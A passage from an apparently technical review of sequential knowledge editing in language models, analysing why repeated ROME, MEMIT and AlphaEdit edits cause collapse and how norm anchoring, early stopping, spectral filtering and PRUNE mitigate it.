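With this repair, edits to these same facts usually fail. C-ROME's success rate was only 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2, whereas edit success normally exceeds 90%. In the numerical example, using k_avg throughout adds 1 to the corner of W instead of 100, so the value for k_bare moves by only 0.01. The model has learned the new fact for texts that mention the subject later, but not for prompts that open with it. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100% in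 the two GPT models, though not in Llama 2. A failed edit is still far better than a ruined model and much easier to notice.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first with a fresh model for each edit and then in one long sequence.

| Setting | Version | Edit success | Paraphrase score | Locality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh model each time | Original ROME | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
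| Fresh model each time | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| One sequence | Original ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| One sequence | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

A third version, p-ROME, used k_bare throughout. It also avoided the sudden collapse, which suggests that the mismatch between keys caused the collapse, not the use of either key alone. However, its edits carried over less well to reworded prompts.

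For GPT-J, locality on fresh models rose by nearly five points, which is too much to come only from removing the edits that disable the model. Those edits make up about 0.4% of CounterFact, so removing them could raise the average by only a fraction of a point. The inconsistent keys must also have made many ordinary edits change unrelated outputs more. In GPT-2 XL, the gain was only about half a point.

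These results overturned the view that disabling edits are a fundamental limit of ROME, and two of the three researchers who had proposed that view helped refute it. The results also weaken an explanation in *WilKE* (2024), which distinguished a "toxicity buildup" from a "toxicity flash" during long sequences of edits and attributed both to always editing the same layer. The flashes disappeared with r-ROME, even though it still edits one fixed layer.

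MEMIT's formula suggests a simpler reason why it resists disabling edits than Gupta and colleagues' first guess, which was that it spreads each change over several layers. For a single fact, the formula reduces to a fraction like ROME's, but with λ + kᵀC⁻¹k as the denominator. Since λ is typically 15,000, the denominator can't come near zero. A tiny denominator therefore can't explain why MEMIT collapsed Llama 2 on the sequence of hard facts, and neither group offers another explanation.

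### The fault in current software

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting edits and uses it to check the explanation on three new facts in GPT-2 XL. The first edit placed Sri Lanka to the south of Australia, with a subject of several tokens at the start of the prompt. The second made Paris the capital of Germany, with a one-token subject in the middle. Neither edit harmed the model. The third placed China in Antarctica, with a one-token subject at the start, and perplexity rose fiftyfold. The denominator and the size of the update were both off by three orders of magnitude, and r-ROME brought them back to normal. The explanation predicted all three outcomes, though three examples are a small test.

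The fault also continued to appear after it was diagnosed. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, ran ROME through EasyEdit, a widely used library that offers the corrected version, r-ROME, only as a separate option. In 1,000 single edits, 95% raised perplexity by less than 0.05%, but four caused collapse. The same four facts caused collapse in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT caused no collapse in either model. The subjects of these facts were Chicago, Arthur, Moscow and Bay. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the collapses result from the way geographical facts are connected, but the mismatched keys are a more likely cause because all four subjects are single words that open their prompts.

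Applying a second ROME edit to restore the original fact did not rescue the collapsed models. For Arthur, this raised average perplexity from about 28,000 to nearly 18 million. A developer therefore needs a saved copy of the earlier weights to recover from a disabling edit.

### What a sudden failure says about accumulation

A sudden collapse late in a sequence of edits is evidence of accumulated damage only if the last edit is harmless when applied alone to an unedited model. With the original ROME, that edit is often harmful by itself. Published counts of how many ROME edits a model can withstand therefore depend partly on how early such an edit happens to appear, and little can be inferred from them about editors that don't have this fault.

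MEMIT's collapse in GPT-J meets that condition, so the earlier edits must have contributed. But applying the last edit first can't show whether all of them contributed a little or a few caused most of the damage. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the sequence with some of the earlier edits left out or reordered.

Slow damage can also build up in a model before a disabling edit occurs. With r-ROME, Gupta and colleagues' repair of ROME, GPT-J's updates still grew larger over the sequence and its performance on other tasks still declined. After 5,000 edits, its locality score was 59.5%, much closer to the 50% expected of a broken model than to the 80.6% it scored after single edits. Gupta and colleagues describe this decline as an inherent limitation of ROME that their repair does not remove. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few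 hundred edits in a long series of real-world updates, so consistent keys do not make long sequences safe.

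## How each edit can make the next one larger

Using consistent keys stopped ROME's sudden failures, but the updates in the repaired version, r-ROME, still grew over a long sequence of edits. The clearest mechanism proposed for compounding damage is based on this kind of growth. An edit usually increases the norm, or overall size, of the matrix it changes, and the larger matrix then leads to a larger change in the next edit.

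Liu and colleagues worked out this mechanism in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, first titled *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*. They use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Below, |W|² is that sum for a matrix W, and |v|² is the squared length of a vector v.

### What one edit adds to the norm

Let C be the identity matrix again, so that the nth edit adds

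ΔW_n = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / |k|²

Now rotate the coordinates so that k points along the first axis, which leaves every norm the same. Multiplying W by k then gives |k| times the first column of W. That column must therefore be v_old / |k| before the edit and v_new / |k| after it, while the other columns don't change. The sum of squared entries changes only through the first column, so

|W_n|² = |W_(n−1)|² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

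If k has length 2, an edit that replaces a value of length 3 with one of length 5 adds (25 − 9) / 4 = 4 to the squared norm. An edit that changed only the value's direction would add nothing, and one that shortened the value would reduce the norm.

The formula therefore allows the norm to fall, but in practice it rises. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into Llama 3, 100 at a time, and the norm of the edited matrices increased at every step. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same growth for several editors and for fine-tuning restricted to a small part of the model, so it is not limited to locate-then-edit methods.

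With any other C, the same formula holds if WC^½ replaces W and C^(−½)k replaces k, where C^½ is the matrix that gives C when multiplied by itself. The squared norm of WC^½ is the average squared length of the layer's output over the ordinary text used to compute C. For ROME with consistent keys, the formula therefore tracks how large the edited layer's outputs have become on ordinary text, which affects the rest of the model more than the size of the weights does.

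### Why the growth may be exponential

The growth of |W|² compounds only if edits add more to it as W grows. Liu and colleagues checked whether they do by measuring keys and values at several points in sequences of edits to Llama 3 and GPT-J. The length of the keys hardly changed. The average |v_old|² and |v_new|² both rose roughly linearly with |W|², but |v_new|² rose more steeply, so the gap between them widened as the matrix grew.

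Call the two slopes s_old and s_new, and let K be the average of 1/|k|². Putting the fitted lines into the formula for one edit gives

|W_n|² ≈ R |W_(n−1)|² + a constant, where R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old)

Since s_new is larger than s_old, R is greater than 1. Each edit multiplies the squared norm by R, so n edits multiply it by about Rⁿ. The constant changes the starting level, but growth is still exponential as long as new values are already longer than old ones at the start.

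Old values get longer as W grows because v_old is W multiplied by k. The steeper slope for new values is an empirical finding, and one plausible reason for it is that a transformer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each later part uses it. If earlier edits have enlarged the hidden state, the editor has to add a larger vector to get the same effect on the answer.

Suppose each edit increases the squared norm by 0.1% of its current value. The table compares this with adding 0.1% of the original value at each edit.

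| Edits | Squared norm if growth compounds | Squared norm if equal steps add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 21,900 | 11 |

The 0.1% rate is an illustration, but its order of magnitude is realistic. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, inserting 10,000 facts with MEMIT multiplied the norm of the edited matrices by more than ten, and so the squared norm by more than a hundred. If the growth rate was steady, the squared norm grew by about 0.05% per fact.

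Over the first 100 edits, the two columns are almost the same, so a short test, such as the 15 ROME edits that Gu and colleagues examined, can't distinguish them. Over thousands of edits, exponential growth looks slow and then explosive on an ordinary graph, even though the percentage increase is constant. A model could therefore go from gradual forgetting to collapse without any unusual edit, once the edited layer's outputs exceed what later layers can handle. This would also explain how inserting a particular fact could set off GPT-J's collapse after about 1,400 MEMIT edits but do no harm as the first edit.

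Liu and colleagues tested the prediction by plotting the logarithm of the norm against the number of edits. Exponential growth should give a straight line, and a straight line closely fitted the results for both models. These runs used the simplest update, with C as the identity matrix. The team repeated the measurements with the usual C and found similar straight-line relations between value lengths and the norm.

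### Fixing the length of each new value

The proposed remedy, norm-anchor scaling, breaks the feedback by fixing the length of each new value vector, v_new. Before the sequence starts, the developer makes trial edits for 1,000 random facts on the unedited model and computes the root-mean-square length of the new value vectors. This was about 5.3 in Llama 3 and 63 in GPT-J. During the sequence, the editor searches for each new value as usual, then rescales it to that length without changing its direction, which takes one extra line of code.

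With the length of new values fixed at τ, the formula for one edit becomes

|W_n|² = |W_(n−1)|² + (τ² − |v_old|²) / |k|²

Old values still get longer as W grows. Once they are longer than τ on average, the typical edit reduces the norm. The norm should then settle near the level at which old and new values have the same average squared length. This limit assumes that the fitted line for old values holds. Without that assumption, the formula shows only that no edit adds more than τ²/|k|² to the squared norm, which therefore grows at most linearly with the number of edits.

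Liu and colleagues added the rescaling to the editors MEMIT, RECT, AlphaEdit and PRUNE, which damps the most extreme directions of change. They inserted CounterFact facts one at a time and defined collapse as the first test at which the combined score was 60% or lower. The table gives the number of edits at that point.

| Editor | Llama 3 | Llama 3, rescaled | GPT-J | GPT-J, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
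| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None in 20,877 | 17,000 | None in 20,877 |

Liu and colleagues report that, with rescaling, editors lasted more than four times as long on average before Llama 3 collapsed. AlphaEdit raises that average; the other three editors lasted 3.4 to 3.8 times as long. In GPT-J, those three lasted only 1.7 to 2 times as long, and AlphaEdit had little room to improve because it already reached 17,000 edits.

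They also report that rescaling raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%, averaging edit success, paraphrase score and locality across the four editors on Llama 3. They compared the rescaled and unmodified versions of each editor just after the unmodified one collapsed. A broken model scores about 50% on CounterFact, so the comparison mostly confirms that the rescaled version had not collapsed yet, and doesn't mean that rescaling adds 37 points at other times.

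The benefit of rescaling does not seem to come from weakening each edit. When Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits, each to a fresh copy of Llama 3, rescaling left MEMIT's success rate at 98.2% and raised AlphaEdit's from 98% to 99%. The paraphrase score fell by just under three points among the quarter of MEMIT edits that rescaling shrank the most. The exact length of the anchor also mattered little. AlphaEdit's combined score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0% and 83.9% for anchor lengths from 4.6 to 6.0.

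### Stopping the search early and penalising large changes

Gupta and colleagues had already tried to control the norm in 2025 and found a related problem in the search for v_new. The search continues after the model has learned the new answer, which pushes the answer's probability far above what is normal for an unedited fact. Unedited Llama 3 gave correct answers to CounterFact questions an average probability of 49%. For edited facts, the average was 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits in batches.

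The first remedy, most-probable early stopping, ends the search as soon as the new answer is the model's top choice in every text used for the search. This lowered the new answer's average probability in Llama 3 to 41% for MEMIT and 61% for EMMET. It also cut editing time by 39% to 76% across the editors and models tested. Stopping early probably reduces norm growth too, since a shorter search usually changes the value less.

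The second remedy adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective for changing the matrix at all, in proportion to the squared Frobenius norm of the change. The update is then

ΔW = RKᵀ (λC + KKᵀ + μI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term matters most in directions that ordinary keys seldom use. C is small there, so its inverse is large and MEMIT can make large changes at little apparent cost. Adding μI limits how large the inverse can get.

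Gupta and colleagues combine the two remedies in a method called ENCORE. They compared it with ordinary MEMIT and with each remedy alone, after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The scores are percentages.

| Version of MEMIT | Llama 3: success | Llama 3: locality | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: locality | GPT-2 XL: success | GPT-2 XL: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.7 | 51.3 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 94.0 | 57.9 |
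| Early stopping | 65.8 | 50.3 | 88.4 | 65.9 | 91.4 | 61.7 |
| Norm penalty | 85.7 | 58.5 | 90.9 | 59.7 | 93.9 | 58.0 |
| Both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 60.4 | 93.2 | 60.0 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in edit success in Llama 3 but makes almost no difference in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues found that it helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than MEMIT. On six general tasks, including MMLU, ENCORE kept both Llama models close to their original performance throughout the 10,000 edits. But unedited Llama 3 scores about 90% on locality, so a score of 60.1% means that neighbouring facts were badly damaged even though the norm was under control.

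Gupta and colleagues attribute the harm from a large norm to what they call importance hacking. The hidden state is a running sum to which every attention and feed-forward part adds a vector. If the vectors from a few layers grow while the rest stay the same, those few dominate the sum. To measure this, they ran Llama 3 on 30,000 Wikipedia passages and added up the lengths of the vectors from all its parts. Layer 8, one of the five edited layers, supplied 1% of the total before editing. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together supplied 85%.

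A larger share makes it easier for an edited layer to override the rest of the model, which helps the edit succeed. But information from other layers, which unrelated tasks may need, then has less influence on the result. If this explanation is right, the norm does harm when it grows out of proportion to the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* similarly concludes that a rising norm is especially harmful when updates are confined to a few layers, though it is not necessarily a concern in general.

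### Treating a sequence as one batch

An earlier method, D4S, controls the norm by changing how edits combine. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons and Solutions for the Decline in Model Performance after Editing*, made 1,000 single edits to GPT-J with ZsRE facts. With MEMIT, the probability of new answers fell close to zero after about 850 edits, just as the norms of the edited layers rose sharply. With ROME, both changes came at about 100 edits. They measured the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which generally rises with the Frobenius norm.

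The MEMIT result is better evidence of accumulation than the ROME result, which may be partly due to the mismatched keys. After 100 ROME edits, GPT-J gave only 1.2% of the new answers, while Llama 2, which mostly avoids the mismatch, gave 97.7%.

Instead of adding a separate change for each new fact, D4S keeps a record of all the edits and computes a single change for the whole set:

ΔW_total = (Σ r_i k_iᵀ) (λC + Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

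Here k_i is the key for the ith fact, r_i is the gap between its desired and current values, and Σ sums over all edits so far. The editor needs to store only the two sums, whose size doesn't grow with the number of edits. Because the second sum includes the keys of earlier edits, the formula accounts for those edits when fitting a new one.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits, edit success with D4S was 96.0% in GPT-J and 87.4% in Llama 2, compared with zero and 2.9% with MEMIT. Huang and colleagues also report that the norm did not increase over 10,000 edits and that performance on other tasks fell only slightly. Their argument that D4S must produce a smaller norm is weaker than these results. They compare the matrices that the two methods invert and reason that the larger one should have a smaller inverse. This does not guarantee a smaller norm, because the changes for different facts can reinforce or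 cancel one another, and the gaps r_i may differ between the methods.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) later gave more general limits. It proves that in the worst case, the norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier ones. If the editor includes a term to protect earlier edits, the norm grows at most logarithmically, which is much slower. If editing in sequence gives the same result as one large batch, the norm stays below a fixed limit. In tests with 10,000 single edits, the measured norms followed the same ranking.

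If no single edit can change the matrix by more than a fixed amount, the norm grows at most in proportion to the number of edits. Exponential growth is far faster and requires changes that get larger as the matrix does, which is what Liu and colleagues measured. The editing formula alone isn't enough to determine whether the growth compounds, because that depends on how the search for v_new responds to an already edited model.

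### How much of the damage norm growth explains

The formula for a single edit is exact for ROME with consistent keys, but only approximate for MEMIT, which allows some error and uses several layers. Liu and colleagues present exponential growth as a proposition with a proof, but the proof holds only if the fitted lines for old and new values continue to hold.

It is less certain that a larger norm makes the model worse. Liu and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between the growing norm and declining edit performance, but this is weak evidence by itself. Any two quantities that change steadily over a sequence of edits will be strongly correlated, and the number of edits could be causing both.

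The remedies provide better evidence, since three different ways of restraining the norm all delayed collapse. But each also has another effect that could reduce the damage even if the norm itself were harmless. Rescaling makes individual edits smaller late in the sequence, the penalty discourages changes in rarely used directions, and D4S protects earlier edits directly.

Several results suggest that the norm is only part of the cause. MEMIT still collapsed in Llama 3 after 1,500 edits, even with rescaling that suppressed the explosive growth in the norm. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit only doubled the norm of Llama 3's edited matrices, while MEMIT increased it more than tenfold. Yet locality was almost as poor with AlphaEdit (52.9%) as with MEMIT (51.3%). Random changes of equal norm can be nearly harmless, so the direction of a change must matter as well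 as its size.

An experiment that varied the order of edits comes closer to testing whether they compound. Liu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact facts by how large a change MEMIT would make for each one in the unedited Llama 3. AlphaEdit's combined score fell to 54.7% after 1,500 edits when the largest changes came first, but was still 82.8% when the smallest came first. Rescaling reduced the spread between orders to less than three percentage points.

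This is what the feedback account predicts, because early growth should make every later edit larger. But after 1,500 edits, the two models had received mostly different facts, and large changes may do more damage whenever they occur. After all 4,000 edits, AlphaEdit's scores were close to 50% in either order, too low to show any lasting effect. A more direct test would be to shrink the edited matrices of a collapsed model back to their original norm and check whether its lost abilities return.

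## Which parts of the weights repeated edits damage

Two changes to a weight matrix can have the same norm but very different effects, because the model relies on some directions in the matrix more than others. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that long sequences of edits cause collapse by disrupting the directions that matter most for general ability. Hu and colleagues argue that individual facts share directions, so changing one affects others.

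### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along the direction v_i, multiplies it by a number σ_i, and outputs the result along the direction u_i. The numbers σ_i are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

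For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. It is the sum of a stronger part, with 1.5 in every position, and a weaker part, with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Without the weaker part, the matrix would still turn (1, 1) into (3, 3), but it would turn (1, −1) into (0, 0).

Zhang and colleagues define a matrix's energy as the sum of its singular values. In this example, the stronger part has three quarters of the energy.

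### The strongest directions in Llama 3

Zhang and colleagues decomposed feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 and rebuilt them using only the components with the largest singular values. The components that made up the top 5% of the energy, which were fewer than 5% of all components because their singular values are unusually large, recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four GLUE tasks. Some of these tasks have only two possible answers, so part of the recovered score may come from guessing.

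They then divided the directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy, and added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to one group at a time. Changes to the input directions in the top fifth of the energy lowered performance sharply, while changes to those in the bottom 30% had little or no effect. Output directions showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that direction matters as well as size, but the comparison isn't quite even. The top group makes up a tenth of the energy with fewer directions than the bottom group, so a change of the same norm alters each of its directions more.

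### How the directions change during editing

Zhang and colleagues tested real edits by inserting 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. AlphaEdit caused the same changes more slowly. GLUE performance collapsed after about 8,000 edits, and after 10,000 the similarity between old and new directions was below 0.3, where 1 means no rotation.

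The timing only partly supports the idea that this rotation causes the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also compared the strongest parts of the matrix as a whole, using those with the top 10% of the energy. This measure drifted at first and dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. So the sharp drop can't have started the decline, although the earlier, slower rotation might have.

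It is also unclear whether edits destroy the original directions. Suppose an edit adds five times the weaker part to the example matrix. The singular values are now 3 and 6, and the strongest direction is (1, −1), at right angles to the old one. Yet the matrix still turns (1, 1) into (3, 3). Apparent rotation may therefore mean that the edits have added something larger alongside the original directions. This is plausible for MEMIT, given how much it increases the norm.

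### Keeping edits away from the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues propose a filter called REVIVE, which a developer can add to an existing editor. It first measures how strongly a proposed change ΔW connects each input direction to each output direction:

α_ij = u_iᵀ ΔW v_j

It then keeps only the connections between weaker directions:

ΔW_safe = Σ_(i>k) Σ_(j>k) α_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Here k is the smallest number of directions that together have at least a chosen share τ (usually 10%) of the energy. Both i and j must be greater than k, so the filter removes any part of the change that involves a protected input or output direction.

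In the two-dimensional example, suppose k is 1 and an edit adds 1 to the top left corner to move the value for the key (1, 0) by (1, 0). The filtered change has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. It leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged, but it moves the edited key's value by only (0.25, −0.25). In a real matrix, the filter should weaken the edit much less, because it protects fewer than a tenth of the directions.

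The formula guarantees an unchanged output only for inputs that lie entirely along protected directions. Real inputs mix protected and unprotected directions, so an update can still change their outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the protected directions as those of the original weights, but in their experiments they recomputed these directions from the current weights before each update. Large changes from earlier edits could therefore become protected and displace some of the original directions.

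The table shows scores for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits in rounds of 100, with and without the filter. NSE is an editor that changes only the neurons most relevant to each edit.

| Editor | CounterFact paraphrase | With filter | CounterFact locality | With filter | ZsRE success | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 84.6 | 48.1 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 83.5 |
| PRUNE | 55.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 0 | 56.6 |
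| RECT | 54.9 | 80.0 | 50.6 | 63.1 | 0 | 84.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 90.1 | 52.3 | 60.2 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| NSE | 44.4 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 94.4 |

NSE probably had high locality without the filter because many of its edits failed and so changed nothing. Models edited with MEMIT or RECT fell to nearly zero on GLUE after 3,000 edits. With the filter, edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits.

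The filter also works with MEND, which is not a locate-then-edit method. After 1,000 single ZsRE edits to GPT-J, MEND's success rate was zero without the filter and 81.2% with it.

Zhang and colleagues extended the CounterFact test to 20,000 edits. With the filter, four editors had success rates between 89.0% and 98.5%, but their locality scores were 57% to 62%, compared with 89.7% for the unedited model. The longer test shows that the edits lasted, but we don't know whether general ability also lasted, because they ran GLUE only up to 10,000 edits.

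Strengthening the protection by raising τ from 5% to 30% improved MEMIT's locality from 59.7% to 71.9% after 10,000 edits, but lowered its paraphrase score from 86.0% to 67.6%.

### Does damage to these directions cause the collapse?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that protecting the strongest directions is enough to prevent the collapse of general abilities. The filtering experiment is better evidence for this than the rotation because it intervenes in the process instead of only observing it. The random changes are also an intervention, but they show only that disturbing the strongest directions can do harm, and edits might do most of their harm in some other way.

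The main problem with the filtering experiment is that the filter also limits norm growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to about 20,900 without the filter, but only to 163 with it. Since norm growth may itself cause damage, the filter's benefit could come from smaller changes, changes in better directions, or both.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the strongest directions stayed in place throughout a filtered sequence. This mostly confirms that the filter works as designed, and can't show that rotation caused the damage to the unfiltered model.

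Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would shrink each MEMIT change to the size of its filtered version while keeping its direction. If the model still collapsed, smaller changes alone could not explain the filter's success. The second would start with a fresh model and apply only the parts of each change that the filter removes. If the spectral account is right, those parts should cause the collapse on their own.

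### PRUNE limits the largest changes

An earlier method, from *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes close to testing whether a collapsed model can recover. The paper decomposed the sum of all the edits to a matrix instead of the matrix itself. In Llama 2, the largest singular value of this sum was about 7 after ten MEMIT edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. With ROME, it rose more slowly, reaching 58 after 200 edits.

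Their method, PRUNE, compares each singular value s of the accumulated change with σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix. If s is greater, PRUNE replaces it with

σ_max + log_α(s / σ_max)

where α sets the strength of the limit. If σ_max were 20 and α were e, the base of natural logarithms, a value of 935 would shrink to about 24. Smaller singular values don't change.

PRUNE shrinks the largest parts of the accumulated change to the weights. In their main tests, Ma and colleagues applied it only once, after the last edit. After 100 MEMIT edits with ZsRE facts, Llama 2's performance on reasoning, summarisation, question answering and inference had fallen nearly to zero. PRUNE brought performance close to the unedited model's level, and most of the edits still worked.

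The PRUNE experiment is the strongest causal evidence in this group. The two models had received the same edits and differed only in the size of a few parts of the total change. The lost abilities must still have been recoverable from the original weights, which fits the idea that edits overwhelm the original directions rather than destroy them. But PRUNE also reduces the norm, so the experiment can't show that direction matters independently of size. It also doesn't show that a model would recover as well after thousands of edits.

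Ma and colleagues justify PRUNE with a theorem about the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. The theorem limits how much a key would have to change for the edited matrix to give the same value that the original key gave before the edit. A higher condition number makes this limit looser. In Llama 2, the condition number rose rapidly because the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest barely changed.

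This does not guarantee that PRUNE preserves anything. A looser limit allows more damage without implying that more occurs. The theorem also requires the relevant part of the change to be smaller than the matrix's smallest singular value, which is unlikely for an accumulated change with a singular value of 935. Because PRUNE leaves anything below σ_max unchanged, many moderate changes can also accumulate.

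PRUNE delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. With MEND, it extended the usable sequence only from about ten edits to 20, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying editor sets an upper limit. After 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 84.6% of the edits still worked when they applied PRUNE several times along the way, compared with 56.8% when they applied it once.

Over longer sequences of edits, PRUNE can be worse than no protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (*AlphaEdit*, 2024) made 2,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J. The success rate was 94.9% with MEMIT, which has no such protection, and 0.15% with PRUNE.

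### Facts that share directions

These findings don't explain why locality stays so low in models that haven't collapsed. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 3,000 edits to Llama 3, one at a time, and locality was 64.4% with or without their filter. DeltaEdit, which keeps new changes at right angles to earlier ones, reached 78.7%. Protecting the directions that matter for general ability evidently does little to preserve neighbouring facts.

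Hu and colleagues offer superposition as a reason. The leak p between two facts is zero only if their keys are at right angles after whitening. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can all be at right angles to one another. If a layer stores more facts than that, some keys must overlap, and no formula can perfectly isolate every edit.

The same algebra predicts which edits suffer most. After n edits, the value of the jth edited fact has shifted by

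Σ_(i=j+1…n) p_ij (v_new,i − v_old,i)

where p_ij is the leak from the ith edited fact to the jth. Only later edits contribute to this sum, so the earliest facts receive the most interference and the latest receives none. This matches gradual forgetting. Taken alone, overlap produces additive damage, because each edit contributes its own shift. The damage would compound if earlier edits also made the later value changes larger.

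Hu and colleagues give examples of pairs of subjects whose keys coincide. In the first layer of GPT-J, p is 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. They therefore expect that if an edit in that layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, it will also change Bukovsky's to French. The value is also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, although different companies make them.

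These pairs probably overlap because the names in each pair end in the same letters or digits, and the editor takes its key from the last token. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer processes each token before attention has added any information from the surrounding text, so two names with the same last token have the same key there. This also explains why the values for the 20 most overlapping pairs drop straight from 1.00 to 0.13. The pairs are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the model treats closely related knowledge in the same way. They also reveal little about ordinary edits, because MEMIT normally edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where context has already affected the keys.

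Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. Confidence fell gradually until the model forgot the facts. Their account predicts this decline, but norm growth could also produce it. Checking whether the facts with the largest overlaps disappear first would be a more specific test.

### AlphaEdit protects a sample of keys

AlphaEdit deals with overlap by confining each change to directions that a sample of existing facts doesn't use. Fang and colleagues collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then decompose K₀K₀ᵀ and take the directions whose singular values are close to zero, which are the ones that the sampled keys hardly use. With these directions as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection matrix is

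P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P keeps the portion that lies along the unused directions and removes the rest, so PK₀ = 0. If the editor adds ΔW P instead of ΔW, then

(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for every sampled key therefore stays the same, however large the change.

Protecting the sampled keys can increase the damage to keys outside the sample. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, an edit to the key (1, 0) also moved the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. If (0.6, 0.8) is in the sample, each row of the change must be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). To move the edited key's value by (1, 0), the top row must then be (1, −0.75). This leaves the value for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the value for the key (0, 1), which the ordinary edit left alone, now moves by 0.75, and the norm of the change rises from 1 to 1.25.

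For a sequence of edits, the full formula is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, and R and I are defined as before. The term with K_p discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't prevent them, so only the original sample has the stronger protection.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100. It achieved 98.9% edit success, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and preserved performance on six general tasks over 3,000 edits. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved their editing scores by 28% and their general-ability scores by 43% on average. This shows that choosing the direction of the changes helps in practice, though the comparison doesn't hold their size constant.

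Even for the sampled keys, the guarantee is only approximate. The sample has far more keys than the layer has directions, so the keys probably have some component in every direction. If the editor accepted only directions with a singular value of exactly zero, it might be unable to make any edits. Fang and colleagues therefore treat values below 0.01 as zero. Each edit can then slightly alter the outputs it is supposed to preserve, and larger changes to the weights can alter them more.

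The proof also covers only a layer's output for a fixed set of keys. Edits to earlier layers can change the keys that reach later ones, while the projection still reflects the original model. Suresh and Hariharan point out that if the editor picks the wrong token or layer, the projection protects the wrong directions. They also found that AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent across newer models, some of which have a different layer structure from the one its code was written for.

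The guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, Suresh and Hariharan found that locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%, even lower than in Llama 3. General abilities also depend on inputs that a sample of Wikipedia facts may not represent, and 1,000 AlphaEdit edits brought one Qwen model close to chance on MMLU.

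## Whether damage must grow with the number of edits

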